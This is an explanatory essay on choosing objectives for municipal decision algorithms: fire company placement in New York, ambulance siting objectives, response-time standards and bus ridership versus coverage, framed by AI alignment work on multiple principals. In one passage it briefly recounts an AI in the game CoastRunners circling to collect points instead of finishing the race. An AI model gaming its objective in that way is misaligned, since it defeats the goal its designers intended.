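# Whose objective an AI should optimize when its principal is a municipality

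## How a city's instructions become an objective

Municipal governments use computer programs to help decide where ambulances wait, which streets a bus serves, which child gets a seat at which school and who moves into subsidised housing. Such a program searches the possible decisions for the one that scores best on some quantity, such as average response time or dollars saved. Choosing that quantity is awkward in a city because the council, the agencies, the courts, the state government and the residents often want different things, and each has some claim on the staff who run the program.

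Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, runs into the same difficulty. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) asked who has the right to decide an AI's objectives when people hold competing values. But when he compared the things an AI might align with (a person's instructions, intentions, preferences or interests), he mostly considered one person and one machine. Cities have had to deal with many people's competing values for decades.

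### A principal with no single mind

In economics, an agent acts on behalf of a principal, which may be a person or a body. A company's manager, for example, is the agent of its shareholders. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) applies this framework to AI and identifies three problems. The objective may fail to capture what the principal wants, the principal may lack the information to check what the agent does, or there may be several principals. In the third case, a system with a precise objective and fully visible workings can still serve one group at the expense of another. LaCroix also notes that a program, unlike a manager, has no interests of its own and only has the objective that people gave it. It therefore matters a good deal which people chose that objective.

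The framework is hard to apply to a city, because it is not obvious that a city wants anything. Lawyers have long had a similar argument about legislatures. The usual view is that the US Congress has no collective intention, because hundreds of members vote for a bill for different reasons and nothing combines those reasons into one. Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, agreed that Congress has no collective intention but rejected this explanation. A company can intend to settle a lawsuit even if most of its staff have never heard of it, because they all accept that the general counsel decides such things. Members of Congress share no such understanding about a bill's sponsors, so Congress has few intentions beyond enacting the text.

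A city council differs somewhat from Congress in that it often delegates decisions. It appoints a manager, or hands a problem to an agency and accepts the result. On those questions it makes sense to speak of what the city wants. But if the council passes a resolution calling for "fair and efficient" bus service and delegates nothing, there is only the text and the majority that voted for it. A programmer who asks what the city meant by "fair" may then find that nobody has the authority to answer.

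Voters also replace some members every few years, but an ordinance stays in force until someone repeals it, and a program keeps running with the numbers its first sponsors chose. A new majority can unknowingly inherit an objective it would never have voted for.

### Who can instruct the staff

A mandate is an instruction with some claim to bind the city's staff. Mandates come from many directions and their force has different sources. The details vary by state and by city charter, but in the United States the pattern is roughly this:

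| Who issues it | Usual form | What gives it force |
|---|---|---|
| Council or elected board | Ordinance, budget, vote on a plan | Law-making and spending powers under state law |
| Mayor | Order to departments, appointments | Executive authority under the charter, in many cities with a veto |
| Agency | Operating standard, eligibility policy | Powers that a council or higher government has delegated, plus control of the daily work |
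| Court | Injunction, settlement order | Power to punish disobedience as contempt |
| State or national government | Statute, regulation | Higher law overrides conflicting local rules |
| Funder | Condition on a grant | The funder can withhold or reclaim the money |
| Residents | Election, referendum, public consultation | Voters can remove officials, and some referendums bind; consultation results usually do not, though the law often obliges a city to consult |

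Legal rank settles some of the conflicts in this table. For example, a council cannot override a court order by vote. But statutes and court orders mostly require or forbid particular things, which usually leaves a wide range of lawful plans for the council, the mayor and the agency to disagree about. Legal rank also does not capture the influence of money, since a city may be legally free to refuse a grant and its conditions but unable to afford to.

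Not all these people work for city hall. The US Census Bureau counts a body as a separate government if it is an organized entity, has governmental character and enjoys substantial autonomy. By that definition, Silva and Wintemute (2026), in *Government Organization Summary Report*, counted 91,438 local governments in 2025. Only 19,489 were municipal governments in the ordinary sense. Another 12,535 were independent school districts, and 40,199 were special districts, which provide one service or a few, such as mass transit, hospitals or fire protection (U.S. Census Bureau, *Special District Governments by Function*). But the U.S. Census Bureau's *Information Collection* explains that the law ties many bodies called "districts" or "authorities" so closely to a city, county or state that the Bureau treats them as subordinate agencies. Similarly, 1,318 school systems belonged to another government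 in 2025, an arrangement common in Massachusetts and Connecticut. A homelessness agency can have two parent governments, like the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority, which the city and county of Los Angeles set up jointly.

A family that needs a bus, a school place and a flat deals with all of these bodies, so it is reasonable to call them all the municipality, even though the Census Bureau uses "municipal" only for city hall.

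### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on its purpose

In principle, an official could reconcile all these mandates by arithmetic. In *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, Lindblom (1959) described an official who lists every value that bears on a policy, works out how much of each is equal to how much of every other, and chooses the policy that attains the most value overall. These exchange rates are weights, numbers that set how much each goal counts against the others in a single objective. Lindblom thought this would take an enormous amount of inquiry, and he contrasted it with a rougher method in which the official pursues one simple goal and ignores most of the others. According to *"Muddling Through"?*, a set of course notes on his article, the rougher method's test of a good policy is whether people agree on it, even if they don't agree that it is the best means to a common objective.

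A conventional program cannot work like that. In Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, Diane Coyle, a professor of public policy at Cambridge, gave the example of emergency loans to businesses during the pandemic. The money could go to the firms with the most employees or to those most likely to repay. Officials can write eligibility criteria for a loan scheme without choosing between these aims. To automate the decision, they have to choose whether to save jobs, maximize repayments, or weight the two somehow.

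Coyle's other example is the algorithm the UK government used in 2020 to produce school grades in place of exams. The algorithm put most weight on reproducing each school's past distribution of grades, which pulled down the best pupils at schools with poor records. It also left out small classes, which spared affluent private schools. After a few days of uproar, the government dropped the results and used teachers' predictions. According to Coyle, the real aim was to prevent grade inflation. Nobody had said so publicly, so outsiders had no chance to point out that holding each school to its past results was bound to be unfair to some pupils.

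Abebe and colleagues (2019), in *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, see an opportunity in the same fact. Computing requires explicit choices about inputs, objectives and constraints, and people who must be precise about their goals may argue more clearly. Coyle allows that this openness could be healthy in the long run, but she worries that compromises "work by politely ignoring inconvenient contradictions", and that publishing the contradiction does not resolve it where people already distrust the institution. Which view is right depends on whether a majority survives once its members have seen the number, and that probably differs from one council to the next.

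### Where a mandate can enter the program

The best place for a mandate is the objective, the quantity the algorithm maximizes or minimizes. The objective is almost always a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal people care about, as minutes until the ambulance arrives stand in for lives saved. Proxies can fail badly when they are optimized. Gabriel describes an AI trained to maximize its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

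If two mandates both go into the objective, they need weights. Alternatively, one of them can become a constraint, a condition that every solution must meet even if meeting it leads to a worse result on the objective. Court orders and statutes tend to become constraints because a city cannot justify disobeying them by pointing to gains elsewhere.

When the city hands out places or homes one by one, it can also use a priority rule or a reserve. A priority rule decides who comes first when there are not enough for everyone. A reserve keeps a share of the places or homes for a named group.

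A priority rule still needs a basis for ranking people. Das (2021), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, distinguishes three that institutions commonly use: who has the greatest need, who would be in the best condition afterwards, and who would improve the most. These can lead to different rankings. Transplant systems often put the sickest patients first, even where treating healthier patients earlier might produce better results overall, because people are disturbed by the idea that a society might abandon someone. The ranking also usually relies on a proxy, such as the MELD score for the severity of liver disease.

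Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, worked out how ranking groups differs from giving each group a fixed share. Say a city has B homes. Under a ranking, the top groups get everything they need until the homes run out partway through some group. Each member of that group has a chance equal to the homes left over divided by the size of the group, and everyone below has no chance at all. With fixed shares, a member's chance is the group's share times B, divided by the size of the group. Here is an invented case with three groups, and reserves of 40%, 40% and 20%:

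| Chance of a home | Group 1 (60 households) | Group 2 (80 households) | Group 3 (160 households) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority rule, 100 homes | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Reserves, 100 homes | 67% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Priority rule, 50 homes | 83% | 0% | 0% |
| Reserves, 50 homes | 33% | 25% | 6% |

Halving the supply of homes halves everyone's chances under the reserves, but under the priority rule it lowers group 1's chance slightly and group 2's to zero. Moon and Guha showed that with a ranking, the relative gap between parts of the population can grow without limit as resources become scarce. The schemes also differ in who loses when one group grows. If 20 more households join group 1 while there are 100 homes, the priority rule houses all 20 and group 2's chance drops from 50% to 25%. With reserves, group 1's chance falls to 50% and the other groups' chances stay the same. So a council that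 picks a scheme when homes are plentiful may get results it did not expect when they are scarce.

### Plan A and plan B

Suppose a school board wants to save money on buses by changing school start times, but also wants to avoid disrupting families. Plan A saves $10 million a year and changes start times at 80% of schools. Plan B saves $4 million a year and changes them at 20%.

Both goals can be combined into one objective by counting each percentage point of schools changed as a cost of w million dollars. Plan A then scores 10 − 80w and plan B scores 4 − 20w, so plan A wins if w is below 0.1 and plan B wins if w is above 0.1. Whoever sets w therefore chooses the plan, and changing w from 0.09 to 0.11 is enough to switch the choice from plan A to plan B.

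Now suppose the board says instead that the plan may change at most 30% of schools. Plan A is ruled out and plan B wins. The board no longer has to choose w, but it does have to choose the limit. Constraints appeal to politicians partly because they can defend "at most 30%" at a public meeting. But the limit is a strong commitment. It would rule out a plan that changed 31% of schools and saved $50 million, and it treats changing 29% of schools as no worse than changing 5%.

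Neither plan beats the other on both counts, so both lie on the trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier, the set of solutions in which no goal can improve without another getting worse. Emmerich and Deutz (2018), in *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization*, distinguish methods in which the decision maker states weights before the search from methods in which the computer finds the curve first and the decision maker then picks a point on it. They also note that for some curve shapes, no weights will select certain points on the curve. Suppose plan C saves $6 million and changes 50% of schools. It saves more than B and disrupts less than A, so it belongs on the curve, and a divided board might well settle on it. Yet no value of w selects it. When w is below 0.1, plan A scores higher than C; when w is above 0.1, plan B does; at exactly 0.1, A and B score 2 each and C scores 1. An analyst who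 offers the board only the plans a weighted sum selects will therefore never offer C. With a constraint that at most 60% of schools may change, however, C is the plan that saves the most.

Showing the board the whole curve also restores some of the flexibility Lindblom described. If the choice is only between A and B, two members who would set w at 0.15 and 0.5 can both vote for B without discussing w. That works for a single decision, but a program that assigns seats every spring or sends out an ambulance every few minutes needs the rule in advance.

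### Programs that learn nothing

Most of the systems that cities have used for decisions like these are optimization programs, matching programs or scoring rules, not AI models that learn their behaviour from data. They are still relevant to AI because someone had to write down the goal. For example, *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi, 2021) points out that the main objective of San Francisco's school matching program was to satisfy families' preferences, while the district also wanted diverse classrooms.

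Learning the goal from data would not solve this problem for a city because, as Gabriel observes, inferring values from human behaviour leaves open whose behaviour to study. Today's AI agents also answer to more than one principal, which economists since Bernheim and Whinston (1986) have studied as common agency. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists the developer, the organisation that deploys the agent, the operator and the end user, and treats whose interests take precedence as partly a question of governance. An agent that takes instructions in ordinary English can start work without anyone entering a value for w. If it then recommends plan A over plan B based on those two goals, it has in effect valued a percentage point of disruption at less than $100,000, and the board will have to infer that figure from the recommendation.

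## Fire engines and ambulances: fast on average or equally fast everywhere

New York City's fire department received 116,000 alarms in 1963 and 227,000 in 1968, with roughly the same number of firefighters. Some of its companies (a company is a vehicle, such as an engine or ladder truck, and its crew) went out more than 8,000 times a year, or nearly once an hour. Mayor John Lindsay's budget director wanted better analysis and turned to the RAND Corporation, a think tank that grew out of research for the US Air Force. The city and RAND created the New York City-RAND Institute, whose fire project ran from January 1968 to September 1975. Green and Kolesar (2004) tell the project's history in *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science*. Kolesar was on the project team.

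Lindsay hired RAND without consulting the agencies it would study, and some of their staff thought the researchers were spies from city hall. The City Council had to approve the contracts and soon wanted a say in the research. The comptroller, Abraham Beame, who had lost the mayoral election to Lindsay, openly opposed the institute. The unions accused the institute of sending efficiency experts with stopwatches to squeeze their members.

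The fire department's senior managers mostly wanted to know how many companies the city needed, and where to put them so that Wall Street, Harlem and the suburbs of eastern Queens all had fair protection. "Fair" could mean getting engines to fires as fast as possible on average, or getting them to every neighbourhood equally fast, and the city would place its companies differently depending on which goal it chose.

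### The square-root rule

Kolesar spent days in a room covered with maps of firehouses and fires, and began to wonder whether a simple law determined how many companies an area needed. Edward Blum, the project's leader, immediately told him that response distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of companies. After months of testing, Kolesar and Blum (1973) confirmed this with theoretical models, simulations and measurements in *Square Root Laws for the Fire Engine Response Distances*.

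The reasoning is short. If N companies share an area A, each covers about A/N. A square of that size has sides of length √(A/N), and the typical trip to a fire is some fraction of that length. Companies that are already out at a fire can't respond to another, so the practical version subtracts them:

D = k √(A / (N − b))

The average distance in miles from the closest available company to a fire is D = k × √(A/(N − b)), where A is the area in square miles, N is the number of companies stationed there, b is the average number that are busy, and k is a constant, about 0.55 for fire engines. *The Deployment of Emergency Services* (Walker, 1975) gives the example of an area of four square miles with ten companies, one of them busy, and a k of 0.5. The average distance is then 0.5 × √(4/9), or a third of a mile.

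Halving the distance takes four times as many available companies. Closing a company makes little difference where there are many. In Walker's example, going from ten companies to nine raises the average distance from 0.33 to 0.35 miles. In a quiet area of the same size with four companies, none of them busy, closing one raises it from 0.50 to 0.58 miles.

Fire departments care about time, though, and nobody knew how fast New York's fire engines went. In the summer of 1971 the department therefore gave stopwatches to thirteen ladder companies and two battalion chiefs. (The union resisted at first, and some of the watches ended up thrown against firehouse walls.) Kolesar, Walker and Hausner, in *Determining the Relation between Fire Engine Travel Times and Travel Distances*, analysed more than 2,000 trips and found that the average travel time T, in minutes, was:

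T = 2.88 √D for trips of up to 0.88 miles

T = 1.35 + 1.53 D for longer trips

On a short trip the driver speeds up or slows down the whole way, so a trip twice as long takes only about 41% more time. Travel time therefore falls with the square root of the number of companies per square mile only if engines travel at a constant speed. On short trips, which are typical of most of New York, it falls more slowly, with the fourth root.

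By these formulas, closing one of the ten companies in Walker's area adds about 3 seconds to the average trip, and closing one of four in the quiet area adds about 9. An official who has to save money will naturally look first at areas with many companies. But the number of alarms matters too, because 3 seconds on each of 4,000 alarms adds up to more delay than 9 seconds on each of 1,000.

### Rider's trade-off parameter

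The department could now estimate travel times for any allocation, but still had to decide which one it wanted. Rider (1976), in *A Parametric Model for the Allocation of Fire Companies in New York*, avoided choosing an objective in advance. His model has a trade-off parameter, P, that the user can vary to see a range of allocations. The model first gives each region enough companies to handle its average workload, then distributes the rest according to P.

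Thomas (1977), in *Applications of Fire Protection Models in Urban Planning*, lists what the settings do. P = 0 equalizes average travel times across regions, P = 1 minimizes the average travel time to all incidents, and values in between give compromises. Values above 1 shift the aim towards giving every company the same workload. An objective that behaves in this way is:

minimize W₁T₁^(1/P) + W₂T₂^(1/P) + … , with N₁ + N₂ + … fixed

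Tᵢ is the average travel time in region i when it has Nᵢ companies, and Wᵢ is the region's weight, such as its number of alarms. At P = 1, the sum is total travel time. As P approaches 0, the exponent grows without limit, so the region with the longest time dominates the sum and the program keeps assigning companies there until the times are equal.

Suppose there are ten companies and two districts of equal size, and the busy district has four alarms for every one in the quiet district. Assume a constant speed, no busy companies and a travel time of 3 minutes in a district that has five companies. The formula then gives these results:

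| Setting | Companies (busy, quiet) | Minutes in busy district | Minutes in quiet district | Average minutes per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P = 0, equal times | 5, 5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.00 |
| P = 0.25 | 6, 4 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 2.86 |
| P = 1, least total time | 7, 3 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 2.80 |
| P = 3, near-equal workloads | 8, 2 | 2.4 | 4.7 | 2.85 |

Before rounding, the number of companies in each district is proportional to its number of alarms raised to the power 2P/(2P + 1). At P = 1 the power is two-thirds, so a district with four times the alarms gets about two and a half times the companies. Compared with equal times, the split of 7 and 3 saves 28 seconds on each trip in the busy district and adds 52 seconds to each trip in the quiet one, so the average improves by only 12 seconds.

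Rider also compared the model's output with New York's existing distribution of companies and found that one value of P nearly reproduced it. The department had been making the trade-off without stating it, though no one may have chosen that value, since the firehouses were built over many decades and for many reasons.

Thomas describes the model's philosophy as leaving any preference between allocations to management. This is mostly right, but P is not the only value judgement in the formula, because someone also has to choose the weights. According to Thomas, false alarms, rubbish fires and fires in abandoned buildings had by then come to outnumber accidental fires. Weighting by alarms could therefore give a different allocation from weighting by dangerous fires. If the busy district has four times the alarms but only twice the dangerous fires, and the department weights by dangerous fires,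 a split of 6 and 4 gives the least total time. In an earlier article, *Introduction to a method for the allocation of fire companies*, Rider described the compromise as one between equal coverage and the least fire risk citywide. A department that takes this literally needs an estimate of risk as well as a count of alarms.

### Who lost a fire company

The department made its best-known changes before Rider's model was in use. In November 1972 it disbanded six of its 375 companies and moved seven others, relying mainly on the square-root rule. In areas with many fires it also began to send fewer companies to alarms that seemed likely to be minor. *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies* (Ignall, Kolesar and colleagues, 1975), which had a co-author who worked for the fire department, put the savings at more than $5 million a year and described the new distribution of companies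 as more equitable.

They meant something close to equal travel times. Thomson (2012), writing in the trade magazine *Fire Engineering*, explains that they looked for areas with short response times where, even after a closure, engines would arrive at least as fast as in other areas with the same hazard. Companies closed in or moved out of areas with short response times, and new companies opened where response times were long.

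More closures followed, and Deborah and Roderick Wallace of Columbia University counted 35 companies cut between 1972 and 1975. In 1975 the department also reduced crews from five to four on engines and from six to five on ladder trucks. Thomson summarizes the attacks on the RAND models that the Wallaces published from the late 1970s onwards. The Wallaces argued that the department should have judged its plans by deaths, injuries, damage and the workload of each company rather than by calculated travel time. They said that the RAND team had checked its formulas only against its own simulation. Most seriously, they found that the closures had generally taken companies from areas with many fires, and argued that this had set off an epidemic of fires. Thomson adds that most of the areas that lost protection were also in the worst economic hardship.

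The two sides argued in the journal *Management Science* in 1980, and the modellers' own papers contain answers to several of the charges. The complaint about validation seems overstated, because the team had timed 2,000 real trips and compared the square-root rule with measured distances. On deaths and damage, Ignall and colleagues said openly that they were presuming that faster responses save lives and property, and that they didn't know how much. Swersey, Goldring and Geyer (1993), in *Improving Fire Department Productivity*, defend travel time on the ground that nobody had managed to establish what a minute of response time is worth. (Swersey had been on the RAND team as well.)

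RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* estimated that, in frame and non-fireproof buildings, the fraction of fires that were already serious when a company arrived rose by about 5% for each extra mile of response distance. By that estimate, a few hundredths of a mile hardly matter. But the averages assume an ordinary day, which strengthens the Wallaces' point about workload. If six of the ten companies in Walker's area are out, having one fewer company raises the average distance by 15%, compared with 6% when only one is out.

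It is harder to judge whether the closures caused an epidemic of fires, because alarms had nearly doubled before the first of these closures, the districts that lost companies already had more fires than others, and the switch to smaller crews came at about the same time. Green and Kolesar mostly write about the politics. They complain that some critics portrayed the researchers as people who would let the city burn for the sake of cost-effectiveness, and that the fire department took credit for the project or left RAND with the blame, whichever suited it.

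The charge that poor districts with many fires lost the most is an objection to the objective itself, so it doesn't depend on the epidemic and better measurements of travel time can't answer it. In the example above, moving from least total time to equal times takes two companies away from the district with 80% of the alarms. *Equity in Stochastic Healthcare Facility Location* (Shehadeh and Snyder, 2021) distinguishes fairness among interchangeable recipients from fairness among recipients with different needs. Equal travel times are fair in the first sense, but the Wallaces were asking for the second. Ignall and colleagues partly accounted for need by comparing only areas of similar hazard, but within a hazard class a district with twice the fires still had no claim to faster engines.

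Where the cuts fall, however, doesn't reveal the objective. Suppose the city in the example already has the split that minimizes total time, 7 and 3, and has to close one company. The average is 2.97 minutes per alarm if it closes one in the busy district and 2.98 if it closes one in the quiet district. So even a department that cares only about the average time per alarm should take the company from the busy district, because that district has more companies to spare.

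Thomson thinks New York still works roughly this way. When the city has money, it puts companies where there are many fires, which makes response times there short. It then cuts in the same places because response times are short. Mayor Michael Bloomberg closed six companies in 2003, and in 2011 the fire department listed another 20 for closure based on response times, the workload from fires in occupied buildings and the number of runs. Of these 26 companies, 21 were in or next to the areas with the most fires and medical calls. In census tracts with more than the average number of serious fires, 22% of residents lived in poverty, compared with 14% elsewhere. Thomson would protect companies first where incidents happen and only then where response times are long. Under this priority rule, districts with few incidents would bear most of the cuts.

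Closing a firehouse is difficult under any objective. In Trenton, New Jersey, an analysis found that the city could get better protection with fewer companies, but the mayor dropped the plan in an election year. New York closed one station during the 1988 Super Bowl to limit protests, and several weeks later 6,000 firefighters marched across the Brooklyn Bridge.

In 1990 the chief administrative officer and the fire chief of New Haven, Connecticut, asked Swersey whether the city could do without one fire company. He and Goldring picked Engine 9. Closing it would raise the citywide average response time by less than five seconds, but they called that figure misleading because the delay would be noticeable only near the firehouse. There, the first engine would arrive about 45 seconds later at about two serious fires a year. The city would save about $750,000. They also wanted to count the second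 engine's arrival time, but found only one attempt to weight it against the first engine's. That attempt, based on interviews with a single New York fire officer, gave the first engine twice the weight of the second.

The chief then suggested cutting a medical unit and a citywide special unit instead, since residents were less attached to those than to their local engine. This led the consultants to notice that medical crews were busy about 15% of the time and fire crews less than 5%. They proposed pairing the crews and training staff for both jobs. The board of finance and the board of aldermen approved the plan, which saved nearly 10% of the firefighting budget. It slightly weakened fire protection but made medical responses substantially faster. Swersey and colleagues judged that the gain more than made up for the loss, which implies an exchange rate between fires and medical emergencies,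 though they didn't put a number on it.

### Where an ambulance should wait

An ambulance service faces the same choice between the average and the worst-off district, and researchers have written down more objectives for ambulances. Suppose a city has one ambulance, which can wait at either of two posts. Of every 100 calls, 80 come from a dense district and 20 from an outer one. From post X, the ambulance reaches the dense district in 5 minutes and the outer district in 16. From post Z, it reaches both in 9. In the formulas, dᵢ is the number of calls from district i and tᵢ is the response time to that district.

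| Objective | Formula | Post X | Post Z | Better post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most calls reached within 8 minutes | maximize Σ dᵢyᵢ, where yᵢ = 1 if tᵢ ≤ 8, otherwise 0 | 80 | 0 | X |
| Most calls reached within 10 minutes | the same, with tᵢ ≤ 10 | 80 | 100 | Z |
| Lowest mean response time | minimize Σ dᵢtᵢ / Σ dᵢ | 7.2 min | 9.0 min | X |
| Most expected survivors | maximize Σ dᵢs(tᵢ) | 22 | 9.5 | X |
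| Best result for the worst-served district | minimize the largest tᵢ | 16 min | 9 min | Z |

The most influential approach in the field is to count the calls that crews reach within a time limit. This is easy to explain, but changing the limit by two minutes reverses the answer in this example, and few council members could say why the limit should be 8 minutes rather than 10.

A simple count also assumes that the ambulance is always free. de Oliveira, de Sá and Martins (2020), in *A multi-period and bi-objective approach for locating ambulances*, describe a version that drops this assumption. If k ambulances can reach a district in time and each is busy a fraction b of the time, the chance that at least one is free is 1 − bᵏ, and the program maximizes

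Σ dᵢ (1 − bᵢᵏ)

where bᵢ is the local workload divided by k. This sounds like a technical refinement, but it can move ambulances from one district to another. Suppose a busy district has 60 calls and enough work to occupy 0.6 of an ambulance, a quiet district has 10 calls and work for 0.1, and the city has two ambulances. The simple count puts one in each district and scores 70 out of 70. With busy ambulances taken into account, that plan scores only 60 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.9 = 33. Putting both in the busy district cuts b there to 0.3 and scores 60 × (1 − 0.3²), or about 55. The quiet district then has no ambulance at all.

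Expected survival is the closest of these to what people care about. Calculating it requires a curve, s(t), which gives the chance of surviving when help takes t minutes. Rautenstrauß and Schiffer (2025), in *Optimization-Augmented Machine Learning for Vehicle Operations in Emergency Medical Services*, cite a Canadian study by De Maio and colleagues (2003), which found that the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest drops steeply in the first five minutes and by a further 23% with each additional minute until defibrillation. The table uses a simplified version in which every call is a cardiac arrest and the chance starts at 100% and falls by 23% every minute. Post X wins easily because saving an early minute raises survival far more than saving a late one. Moving from Z to X raises survival in the dense district from about 10% to 27% and lowers it in the outer district from about 10% to 2%.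 A service that maximizes survival in this way will more or less give up on patients it can't reach quickly.

Most calls are not cardiac arrests, and for many emergencies nobody knows well how much harm a delay does. *New Heuristics for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty* (Guigues, Kleywegt and Nascimento, 2024), which uses data from Rio de Janeiro, penalizes delay differently for each type of emergency and also accounts for how well the crew's skills match it. Some patients are better served by a basic ambulance 10 minutes away, others by an advanced one 20 minutes away. The method may also keep a minor call waiting on purpose when few ambulances are free. These penalties reflect need more closely than the mean response time does, but a medical authority has to supply a large table of them, which residents would find hard to check.

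Looking only at the worst-served district goes to the other extreme, since it ignores how many people live there. Z would still be chosen if the outer district had one call in a thousand. Shehadeh and Snyder trace the idea to the philosopher John Rawls and note that a planner can use it as either the objective or a constraint. One well-known ambulance model uses it as a constraint. It requires the service to reach everyone within a generous time limit, then maximizes the number of calls that two ambulances can reach within a stricter one. With a generous limit of 15 minutes, the city in the example would have to reject post X, which misses the limit by one minute, and would reach nobody within 8 minutes.

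Lodi, Olivier and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness over Time in Dynamic Resource Allocation with an Application in Healthcare*, suggest taking turns. An ambulance can't be in two places on the same day, but over several days it can serve both. If τᵢ(x) is the benefit to district i from arrangement x, the program looks at each district's average over T periods,

yᵢ = (1/T) Σ τᵢ(x(t))

and picks the sequence that makes these averages as equal as possible. By this standard it would be perfectly fair to help nobody, so Lodi and colleagues add a limit on how much total benefit the plan may sacrifice in any period, and they leave it to the decision-maker to set the limit. In their simplest case, one indivisible resource is worth 2 to one party and 1 to another. No single allocation is fair, but over three periods the first party can have it once and the second party twice, which gives each an average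 of two-thirds.

Taking turns only helps when there is no good compromise. Suppose the city also had a post Y that reached the outer district in 5 minutes and the dense one in 16. Alternating between X and Y would give both districts an average of 10.5 minutes, while Z gives them 9 every day. Lodi and colleagues prove more generally that if any mixture of allowed arrangements is itself allowed, and benefits are proportional, rotation adds nothing to fairness. More fundamentally, the average may be the wrong thing to equalize. Rotation equalizes people's chances beforehand, which may be enough for a council. But someone whose heart stops on the wrong day gets no benefit from the ambulance that will be nearby tomorrow, and their family probably won't think equal chances were enough.

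### What a response-time standard rewards

Many places settle the matter with a response-time standard. In the 1970s, Fairfax County, Virginia, used five minutes, including dispatch time. Under NFPA 1710, the US guideline that Thomson applied to New York in 2012, an engine company should be able to reach 90% of incidents within 240 seconds of travel. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, wrote the guideline, which binds a city only if a government adopts it.

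New York's fire department looked good on the city's preferred measure, average response time. It reported a citywide average of 4 minutes and 3 seconds for fires in buildings in the 2011 fiscal year. Thomson examined about 21,000 serious fires from 2002 to 2010 and found nearly the same average, 4:01, but about 46% of the responses took longer than four minutes. The guideline would allow 10%. This comparison is a little unfair to the city if its figures include any time before the engine starts moving, which the guideline leaves out. The same data can therefore make a department look good or bad, depending on whether its managers are held accountable for the average or for the share of responses within a time limit.

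A 90% rule counts an engine that arrives after 241 seconds as a failure, just like one that arrives after 11 minutes, so a chief who wants to improve the score has reason to work on the near misses and ignore the longest delays. The late 10% can also all come from one district. If the outer district in the ambulance example had only 8 calls in 100, post X would reach 92% of calls within 8 minutes and meet a 90% rule, however long the outer district waited. With 20 calls in 100, X fails the rule. To protect small districts, a city has to apply the percentage to each district separately, which usually costs more.

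### Belo Horizonte and San Francisco

De Oliveira and colleagues used data from Belo Horizonte, Brazil, to study plans that let ambulances move between bases during the day as demand shifts. They measured coverage in two ways, first assuming that ambulances are always free and then assuming that they are sometimes busy. The best plans raised coverage by up to 31% on the first measure and up to 24% on the second. Moving ambulances during the day improved coverage by up to 21% and 15%, respectively, over plans that kept them in place.

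These plans needed more bases, which cost money. De Oliveira and colleagues fixed the number of bases, found the highest coverage for that number, and repeated this for other numbers to draw a trade-off curve without putting a price on a covered call. The curve flattened after about 28 bases on the first count and 30 on the second, so further bases would add little coverage. But it plots only money against total coverage, so it doesn't show which neighbourhoods remain uncovered.

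Rautenstrauß and Schiffer used San Francisco's 911 call data to train a program that decides in real time which ambulance to send to a call and where to send it afterwards. Many services send the closest free ambulance and return it to a fixed base, which can leave an area without ambulances when the next call comes in. The researchers first computed the best decisions for past days as if every call were known in advance. They then trained a statistical model to imitate those decisions using only what a dispatcher would know at the time. When a call arrives, the model assigns values to the possible moves, and a conventional optimization program picks the best feasible one. In tests with various numbers of ambulances and calls, this cut the mean response time by up to 30% compared with current practice. Earlier methods cut it by about 7% to 10% in comparable settings.

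Rautenstrauß and Schiffer chose to have the program minimize the mean response time, and their formula counts every call equally, whatever the emergency and wherever the patient lives. They give meeting legal requirements as one reason to reduce response times, but a lower mean doesn't ensure compliance with a law that sets a time limit for a share of calls. In the example with two posts, moving the ambulance from Z to X cuts the mean by 20% but makes the outer district wait 16 minutes instead of 9. If a city had bought such a system to comply with a 10-minute limit, this move would reduce the share of calls within the limit from 100% to 80%.

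## Bus networks: more riders or wider coverage

A bus agency with a fixed budget faces a choice like the fire department's between a fast average response and equal service everywhere. Frequent routes through dense areas attract the most riders, while infrequent routes to every neighbourhood leave the fewest people without a bus. Politicians usually want both. Streetsblog SF's *Jarrett Walker* (2013) describes a familiar pattern in which buses are crowded in one part of a city and nearly empty elsewhere, and an elected official then demands that the agency stop wasting money on the empty ones.

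Jarrett Walker, a transit consultant (not the Walker of the fire studies), calls the two goals ridership and coverage. To see how they conflict, suppose a town has 100,000 residents and ten buses. Two main streets have 30,000 residents each, and eight outlying neighbourhoods have 5,000 each. A round trip on any route takes an hour, so one bus provides hourly service and four provide service every 15 minutes. A main street with n buses attracts 2,000 × √n riders a day, and an hourly bus to an outlying neighbourhood attracts 200. Riders arrive at random, so on average they wait half the time between buses.

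| Plan | Buses on each main street | Average wait there | Outlying neighbourhoods with an hourly bus | Residents near a stop | Riders a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most riders | 5 | 6 min | 0 | 60% | 8,900 |
| 80% of buses for ridership | 4 | 7.5 min | 2 | 70% | 8,400 |
| 60% of buses for ridership | 3 | 10 min | 4 | 80% | 7,700 |
| Full coverage | 1 | 30 min | 8 | 100% | 5,600 |

Full coverage reduces the town's number of riders by more than a third and makes people on the main streets wait five times as long. If the council asks the agency to "serve as many people as possible", it could mean the first plan or the last, depending on whether the council is counting the people who ride the bus or everyone who could ride it.

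### Houston's 80%

Houston's transit agency, METRO, put this choice to its board, which local governments appoint. According to Jarrett Walker + Associates' *Houston METRO Transit System Reimagining*, the agency wanted to redesign the network from scratch, partly to end the perception that buses were only for the most desperate riders. In *Houston's reimagined network* (Human Transit, 2015), Walker estimated that only 55–60% of the existing service was where it would be if ridership were the only goal. After looking at several scenarios, the board asked for a network that devoted 80% of the budget to ridership. With no new money, coverage would therefore fall from 40–45% of the budget to 20%, a cut of about half.

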